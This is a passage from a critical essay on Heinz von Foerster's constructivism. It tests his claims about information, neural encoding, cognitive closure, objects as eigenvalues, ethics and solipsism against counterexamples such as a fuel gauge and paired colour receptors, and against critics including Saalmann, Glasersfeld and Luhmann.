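The pair of words probably alludes to *Chance and Necessity*, the 1970 book by Monod, who helped to initiate the Royaumont colloquium, though von Foerster does not name him. Monod traced evolution to random mutations, which organisms then reproduce and natural selection sifts. Bich and Arnellos place his book in the mainstream molecular biology that autopoiesis theorists opposed, so von Foerster had a reason to challenge its title.

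Von Foerster's argument covers some kinds of chance better than others. We call a coin toss random because we do not know the coin's speed and spin, and someone who knew them could predict how it lands. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, there is nothing further to know that would let us predict when a radioactive atom will decay. An observer's inductions fail in both cases, so we cannot tell from the failure alone whether chance is only in our descriptions.

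### The fuel gauge and the 1959 address

Proposition 11 reads in full: "The environment contains no information. The environment is as it is." In *Argumente gegen die Radikalität des Radikalen Konstruktivismus*, Saalmann (2007) reports a relevant example from Ralf Nüse, a critic of constructivism. A driver can learn something about the petrol in the tank from a fuel gauge, even though the gauge neither is petrol nor resembles it. The gauge only has to vary with the level. Von Foerster had stressed a similar lack of resemblance in the case of nervous tissue, but the example shows that this does not stop one thing from being informative about another.

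Von Foerster could have answered with a point he made in an interview, that the hands of his watch are just hands and information arises in the person who looks at them. The same holds for the gauge, since a passenger who has never seen one learns nothing from the needle. But if someone cuts the wire to the gauge, the driver reads the needle as skilfully as before and gets the level wrong, because of a change in the car, not in the driver. Such a link can also be used without an observer, as when the float in a cistern rises with the water and shuts the valve.

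Saalmann makes a similar point about the senses. A single nerve cell signals only how strongly something excites it, but the brain receives signals from many cells, and these are distributed in space and change over time. The stimuli therefore arrive with some structure, though the brain still has to interpret them.

If information is by definition a set of relations that an observer can compute, Proposition 11 is true, because the definition leaves no information for the environment to contain. But the definition does not exclude links like the one between the tank and the needle, without which the driver's inferences would succeed only by luck. In note 9.4, von Foerster himself distinguishes the environment, E, from the observer's internal representation of it, E(Ω, E).

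Von Foerster had once argued for this structure himself. In an address in Chicago on 5 May 1959, the source of his 1960 paper on self-organizing systems, he said that such systems do not exist. By the second law of thermodynamics, a system can lower its entropy, a measure of disorder, only if entropy rises elsewhere, so a system that organised itself without an environment would break this law. He then concluded that "The environment has structure", because entropy is still increasing and there must therefore still be order to lose.

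He measured order with a quantity that he took from Shannon:

R = 1 − H/Hₘ

H is the entropy of the system and Hₘ is the highest value it could have. Suppose the tank has four equally likely levels and the needle has four positions. If the two were independent, there would be 16 equally likely combinations, so Hₘ is 4 bits. If the needle follows the level, only four combinations occur, so H is 2 bits. The order is then 1 − 2/4 = 1/2. An observer chooses to distinguish four levels rather than, say, the colours of the needle, but this choice does not cause the needle to follow the petrol level.

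In the same address he argued that other people and a world are real. In his example, a man in a bowler hat insists that he alone is real and that he imagines everyone else. The people he imagines resemble him, so each of them may also claim to be the only real one and to be imagining him. They cannot all be right, and von Foerster removed the conflict by postulating a common world. The argument fails as a proof, because the solipsist can answer that figures in a dream may claim anything and be wrong. Von Foerster himself put the word "proof" in quotation marks. The man and his imagined critics represent each other as the two organisms do in the theory of communication, but in 1972 von Foerster no longer concluded that they share a world.

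Proposition 12 leads back to the beginning, where the environment "is experienced as the residence of objects". On a second reading, we know that an organism does the experiencing. We can also supply the criterion for sorting representations that the formulas for objects lacked, since an organism has to sort them in a way that preserves its integrity. Von Foerster does not draw this conclusion, and it would create a problem for him, because the criterion works only if the environment makes some ways of sorting fail.

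## What von Foerster's later constructivism took from the paper

Several ideas that readers associate with the 1972 paper are two years older. In *Thoughts and Notes on Cognition* (1970), von Foerster complained that people speak of storing and retrieving information when their systems only store and retrieve books, tapes and microfiche, which yield information once a human mind looks at them. He compared this usage to calling a garage a "transportation storage and retrieval system".

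The earlier essay ends with six numbered propositions, laid out like the twelve in the 1972 paper. The sixth, that the environment contains no information, has the same wording as Proposition 11 in the 1972 paper. In the essay, von Foerster also derives "yes" and "no" from approach and withdrawal and quotes the same passages from Langer and Wittgenstein. He numbers the Wittgenstein passage correctly in the essay, so the error in the 1972 paper probably arose when he reused the text.

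The 1970 propositions do not include the computation of objects and events, the theory of communication, or the idea that computing a relation is a way of representing it. They define an organism as a "bounded, autonomous unit" whose organisation depends on how its neighbouring cells interact. By 1972 the definition of life no longer included a boundary or parts.

### Cognition in four steps

Von Foerster presented his formula for cognition twice in the spring of 1973. The first occasion was "Cybernetics of Epistemology", the lecture that appeared in print in 1974, which he gave in Nuremberg on 28 March. On 15 April he spoke to a conference on environmental design in Virginia, and this lecture became the better-known version. There, von Foerster (1973), in *On Constructing a Reality*, rewrites the word "cognition" in steps:

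1. computing a reality
2. computing descriptions of a reality
3. computing descriptions of descriptions of descriptions, and so on
4. computations of computations of computations, and so on

Von Foerster writes "a reality" in the first step because he rejects the common view that when I see a table and then touch it, the touch confirms what I saw. He holds that sight and touch correlate, and that the correlation generates an experience I describe as "here is a table". In Nuremberg he appealed to Ockham's razor, the rule that one should drop unnecessary assumptions. But the assumption that the table exists isn't unnecessary, because it explains why my hand meets resistance just where my eye sees an edge.

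In the second step, von Foerster concedes that cognition can at best compute descriptions of wristwatches or galaxies, since nobody computes the objects themselves. The third step draws on neurophysiology. Nerve networks operate on the image on the retina, further networks operate on their results, and eventually the person says "here is a table". Von Foerster then draws an arrow from the end of his phrase for cognition back to its beginning, dropping the word "reality". The fourth step follows because computing a description is a kind of computing.

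This formula dates from 1973, although the phrase "descriptions of descriptions of descriptions" already occurs in the 1970 propositions. Proposition 6 of the 1972 paper supplies the step behind the formula by letting one computation work on the result of another.

But a recursion also needs a starting input. "Double it, and double the result" yields no number until someone supplies the first one. The innermost bracket of the corresponding 1970 expression holds the activity of the sense receptors, but in 1973 that place is empty.

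### What a nerve cell leaves out

Von Foerster cites the "principle of undifferentiated encoding" as evidence that the brain must do a great deal of computing. A nerve cell's response shows how much stimulation occurs at some place on the body, but not what causes it. When a rod in the retina absorbs light, for example, cells further along discharge more often if the light is stronger, but the discharge doesn't indicate that light caused it. He adds that there is no colour "out there", only electromagnetic waves, and no heat, only moving molecules.

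Von Foerster takes this account of what is "out there" from physicists, who also know the world only through their nerve cells. In Nuremberg, he had called it "cheating" when researchers compare an animal's nerve signals with what they already know about the world. Yet his principle depends on this comparison, because we can find out that a rod's signal leaves out the nature of light only if we know something about light that we did not get from that signal.

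Saalmann's objection that the brain receives signals from many cells applies to this principle. We can test it with von Foerster's 1970 formula, in which a receptor's response equals the strength of the stimulus times the receptor's sensitivity to it. Suppose receptor A has a sensitivity of 0.8 to red light and 0.2 to blue, and receptor B the reverse.

| Light | Response of A | Response of B |
|---|---|---|
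| Red, strength 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Blue, strength 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Red, strength 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

A response of 2 from cell A could mean strong blue light or weak red light, as von Foerster's principle implies. But A responds four times as strongly as cell B to red light of any strength, and a quarter as strongly as B to blue. Comparing the two responses therefore distinguishes red from blue, which neither response can do alone. Von Foerster wrote in 1970 that such differences are "integrated out", but this is true only of each cell taken separately. Human colour vision compares the responses of three types of cone cell in a similar way.

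Von Foerster's own example of neural computation also supports Saalmann. In a simple network, each receptor excites the nerve cell below it with a strength of 2 and inhibits that cell's two neighbours with a strength of 1 each. The effects cancel under even light, since 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. If an obstacle shades some of the receptors, the last nerve cell on the lit side is inhibited by only one neighbouring receptor, so it responds, since 2 − 1 = 1. The network does compute the abstract notion of an edge, as von Foerster says, but only when something is blocking the light.

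The lecture also describes several demonstrations that people perceive more or less than the stimulus contains. Naeser and Lilly repeatedly played a recording of the word "cogitate" to about 200 people, who reported hearing 758 other words and phrases, among them "count to ten" and "Cape Cod you say". The listeners clearly contributed a great deal, but many of the alternatives sound like "cogitate", so the tape still limited what people heard. We also call these experiences errors only because we know what was on the tape. Saalmann quotes a more general objection by the psychologist Ralf Nüse and his colleagues, who argue that we can explain why illusions occur only if we assume that organisms can perceive the world.

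As his last piece of neurological evidence, von Foerster puts the number of sensory receptors at 100 million and the number of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, at 10,000 billion. From their ratio, he concludes that we are 100,000 times more receptive to changes in our internal environment than in our external one. But the number of places where something can act is not a measure of how strongly it acts. A post office may have one slot for letters and a thousand pigeonholes for sorting them, but what ends up in the pigeonholes still depends on what people put through the slot. In the Nuremberg lecture, von Foerster also noted that temperature and hormone levels inside the skull stay remarkably constant. If so, there may be few internal changes to be receptive to. The count shows that most of the nervous system works on signals from other parts of itself, but not whether this work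 preserves or destroys the order in the incoming signals.

### Two loops and a doughnut

In 1972 the symbol Ω appeared inside the organism's own expression. In 1973 von Foerster gives this circularity a body. He draws the nervous system as a grid of nerve bundles with the sense organs along the left side, the muscles along the right and the pituitary gland along the bottom. Signals that travel from left to right move the muscles, and the movement changes what the sense organs register. Signals that travel downwards stimulate the pituitary, which alters the chemistry of the synapses and so changes how the whole network operates. (He has the gland release steroids. In fact its hormones prompt other glands to do so.)

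Von Foerster calls this "double closure" because the system operates on what it senses and also on its own way of operating. To show the closure, he rolls up the grid so that the left side meets the right and the top meets the bottom, forming a torus, or doughnut shape. The environment is still included, but only as the seam where muscles and sense organs meet. What happens at that seam can still matter a good deal, since when I push a door, my next sensation depends on whether it is locked.

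In the Nuremberg lecture, von Foerster reports an experiment on the first loop. At the BCL, people looked through a stereoscope at shapes that seemed to float in space and change strangely. A computer generated the shapes by projecting a four-dimensional object into three dimensions. The object was, for example, a hypercube, which relates to a cube as a cube does to a square. Two hand controls rotated the object, one in the three familiar dimensions and the other through the fourth. Most newcomers who worked the controls realised within 20 to 40 minutes that they were seeing a single object. When the instructor worked the controls and patiently explained the geometry, it took four to eight hours.

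The experiments were still going on, and he does not give the number of participants. A difference this large nevertheless suggests that people learn to see an object by acting on it, which is what he wanted to show. But the computer program fixed how each shape followed from the last, and no movement of the controls could change those rules, so the participants did not make up what they learned.

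Von Foerster goes on from double closure to a postulate he calls "cognitive homeostasis": the nervous system is organised, or organises itself, "so that it computes a stable reality". He does not define "stable" in the lecture, but it cannot mean unchanging, since an animal has to notice when a predator moves. In Nuremberg he said that stable realities pose an eigenvalue problem.

### Objects as eigenvalues

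He took up this problem in "Objects: Tokens for (Eigen-)Behaviors", which he presented in Geneva in 1976 for Piaget's eightieth birthday. Piaget had described dealings with an object as a cycle in which a person observes, coordinates actions, observes again and so on. Von Foerster puts everything that the person observes into one variable, obs, and all the coordinating into one operation, COORD:

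obsₙ = COORD(obsₙ₋₁)

A value that satisfies obs = COORD(obs) no longer changes when COORD is applied to it. Von Foerster calls it an eigenvalue, from the German *eigen*, "own". His first example is the operation "divide by two and add one". Starting with 4 gives 3, 2.5, 2.25, 2.125 and so on, while starting with 1 gives 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. Both sequences approach 2, because every step halves the distance to it. The recursion still needs a starting value, but any number leads to 2. This partly fills the empty place in the 1973 formula.

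On this account, an object is a "token" for a stable behaviour. A baby holding a ball adjusts its grip to what it feels, which changes what it feels, and it keeps adjusting until the grip and the feeling sustain each other. "Ball" is our name for this stability. This is an advance on the 1972 paper, whose formula for an object relied on indices that already specified which representations belonged to the same object. The new equation has no such indices, and a candidate can fail to satisfy it. For example, 3 is not an eigenvalue of "divide by two and add one", because the operation turns it into 2.5.

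Von Foerster claims that eigenvalues are always discrete, or separate from one another, even if the possible starting values form a continuum. He needs this claim because he identifies eigenvalues with objects, which we perceive as separate. He argues that a small deviation from an eigenvalue either disappears or leads to another eigenvalue. The identity operation, which leaves everything as it is, refutes the claim. Every number is an eigenvalue of this operation, and a deviation of 0.1 remains 0.1 however often we repeat the operation.

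Differentiation, one of von Foerster's own examples, also has a continuum of eigenfunctions, so this property isn't limited to the identity operation, which someone might dismiss as trivial. He gives eˣ as the eigenfunction because its derivative is again eˣ, but every multiple of eˣ, such as 2eˣ or 2.1eˣ, is also its own derivative. A deviation also doesn't have to end at another eigenvalue. The only eigenvalue of doubling is 0, and a deviation of 0.1 grows to 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and beyond.

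It is true, more narrowly, that stable eigenvalues are separate from one another. An eigenvalue is stable in this sense if the operation draws all nearby values towards it. No second eigenvalue can lie among those values, because the operation leaves every eigenvalue unchanged. Whether a baby's dealings with a ball have stable eigenvalues is an empirical question, and the 1976 paper contains no measurements of behaviour.

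Von Foerster concludes that objects appear to reside "exclusively in the subject's own experience" of coordinating sensation and movement, but his notation suggests that the subject's surroundings also matter. He writes movements as a function of sensations, m = M(s), and sensations as a function of movements, s = S(m). M may describe the creature alone, but S cannot, because the same push produces different sensations at a locked door and an open one. The eigenvalues of the whole loop depend on both M and S, so although the experience is the subject's own, which experiences are stable depends partly on the door.

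### Autonomy and responsibility

Von Foerster only touches on ethics in the 1972 paper, where he blames the ethical problems of science on the exclusion of the observer. In "Cybernetics of Epistemology", he derives an ethical principle from double closure. He argues that because both loops close, the causes of my actions lie within me and not in somebody else. I am my own regulator, and "autonomy means responsibility". Heteronomy, the opposite of autonomy, lets people blame others for their own actions.

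Earlier in the same lecture, however, he says that we can find the cause of a present effect in the past or in the future, depending on where we cut the causal circle. By the same reasoning, we could find it inside or outside the person. If someone shouts and I turn round, the shout belongs to the loop as much as my neck muscles do. His conclusion is also too broad, because he ascribes autonomy to every living organism, and nobody holds a tadpole responsible for what it does. A sleepwalker has both loops too. Responsibility seems to require the ability to consider alternatives, which closure does not guarantee.

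The "ethical imperative" that ends the April lecture does concern alternatives: "Act always so as to increase the number of choices." Von Foerster does not say whose choices count, or whether a choice between harmful options counts as much as one between beneficial options. In "Disorder/Order", he changes the wording to "I shall act" and refers to the "total number of choices". By then he wanted to replace "Thou shalt" commands with rules that people give themselves.

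In a lecture that appeared in French in 1991, von Foerster bases responsibility on our freedom to answer questions that are undecidable in principle. Neither logic nor evidence forces an answer to such questions, he says, so we are free to choose one and are responsible for the choice. One of his examples is whether I am apart from the universe or part of it. In 1972, he thought that contradictions in classical science made it necessary to include the observer. The later view is a considerable change, because such contradictions cannot settle the question if it is undecidable.

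### The charge of solipsism

If each nervous system computes its own reality, this looks like solipsism, the view that only I exist and that I imagine the rest. Von Foerster admits in the April lecture that this was "precisely" what he had been saying, but only about a single organism. To discuss two, he brings back the man in the bowler hat from his 1959 address, whose imagined people may each claim to be the only real one. He now appeals to a "principle of relativity", under which a claim fails if it holds for each of two cases separately but not for both together. He stresses that nobody can prove the principle and each of us is free to adopt or reject it. Those who adopt it conclude that "reality = community".

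So von Foerster is inviting the solipsist to make a different choice, not refuting him. He also says that the solipsist's claim fails when "I invent another autonomous organism". But if I merely invented the other person, I am still alone, and if I didn't, my environment contains something I did not invent. Von Foerster could avoid this difficulty by relying on the exact wording of his postulate, that the environment "as we perceive it" is our invention. I may construct my picture of a friend without constructing the friend. On that reading he was never a solipsist, but he also has no grounds for dismissing a world beyond the picture.

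After the lecture on order and disorder, the neuroscientist Karl Pribram asked why things happened in his laboratory that surprised him. Von Foerster replied that Pribram was inventive enough to invent even his surprises, then told a story about Castaneda and Don Juan. The exchange was published in 1984, eight years after de Mille's exposé of Castaneda. The joke doesn't answer Pribram's question, because an experimenter chooses the question and the instruments but not the surprising result.

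### Glasersfeld, Luhmann and eigenforms

Ernst von Glasersfeld, whose radical constructivism became the best-known position of this kind, had a better answer to Pribram. Saalmann reports that von Glasersfeld replaced the idea that knowledge depicts the world with the idea that it fits the world. A piece of knowledge is "viable" as long as it does not run into constraints or obstacles. Someone who crosses a dark room without bumping into anything has a viable route but no picture of the furniture. On this view, people are surprised when their knowledge runs into an obstacle.

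This allows the environment to make some constructions fail, as von Foerster's account of objects requires. Saalmann thinks it also exposes an ambiguity, because radical constructivists say both that our constructions are independent of reality and that they have to work in it. A person who bumps into the same thing from three sides learns roughly where it stands, and so knows something about the room, even if only from failures.

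The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann went further, claiming in 1988 that knowledge is possible only because it has no independent access to reality. Philosophers had asked how it is possible despite lacking such access. Saalmann answers that Luhmann also calls knowledge uncertain, which makes sense only if there is something we could be wrong about.

Mathematicians have done more with the 1976 paper than with the 1972 equations. Louis Kauffman uses the term "eigenform" for a form that an operation leaves unchanged. One of his examples is an endless nest of boxes, which stays the same when someone draws another box around it. The operation clearly defines the form in this case, but the nest is a mathematical object and does not show that tables and chairs arise in this way.

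For von Foerster's eightieth birthday, Luhmann sent him two questions, asking whether knowledge works only because the knowing system is closed, and where eigenvalues form. In a lecture in Bielefeld in February 1993, von Foerster put off his answers and offered Luhmann two research problems. One was to extend the theory of recursion from numbers to functions of functions, and the other was to find rules by which two autopoietic systems could combine into a third. He remarked that the inventors of autopoiesis had not supplied such rules. In his 1972 paper, he had described two organisms, Ω and Ω*, that compute each other, but he had not explained how they might form a larger whole.
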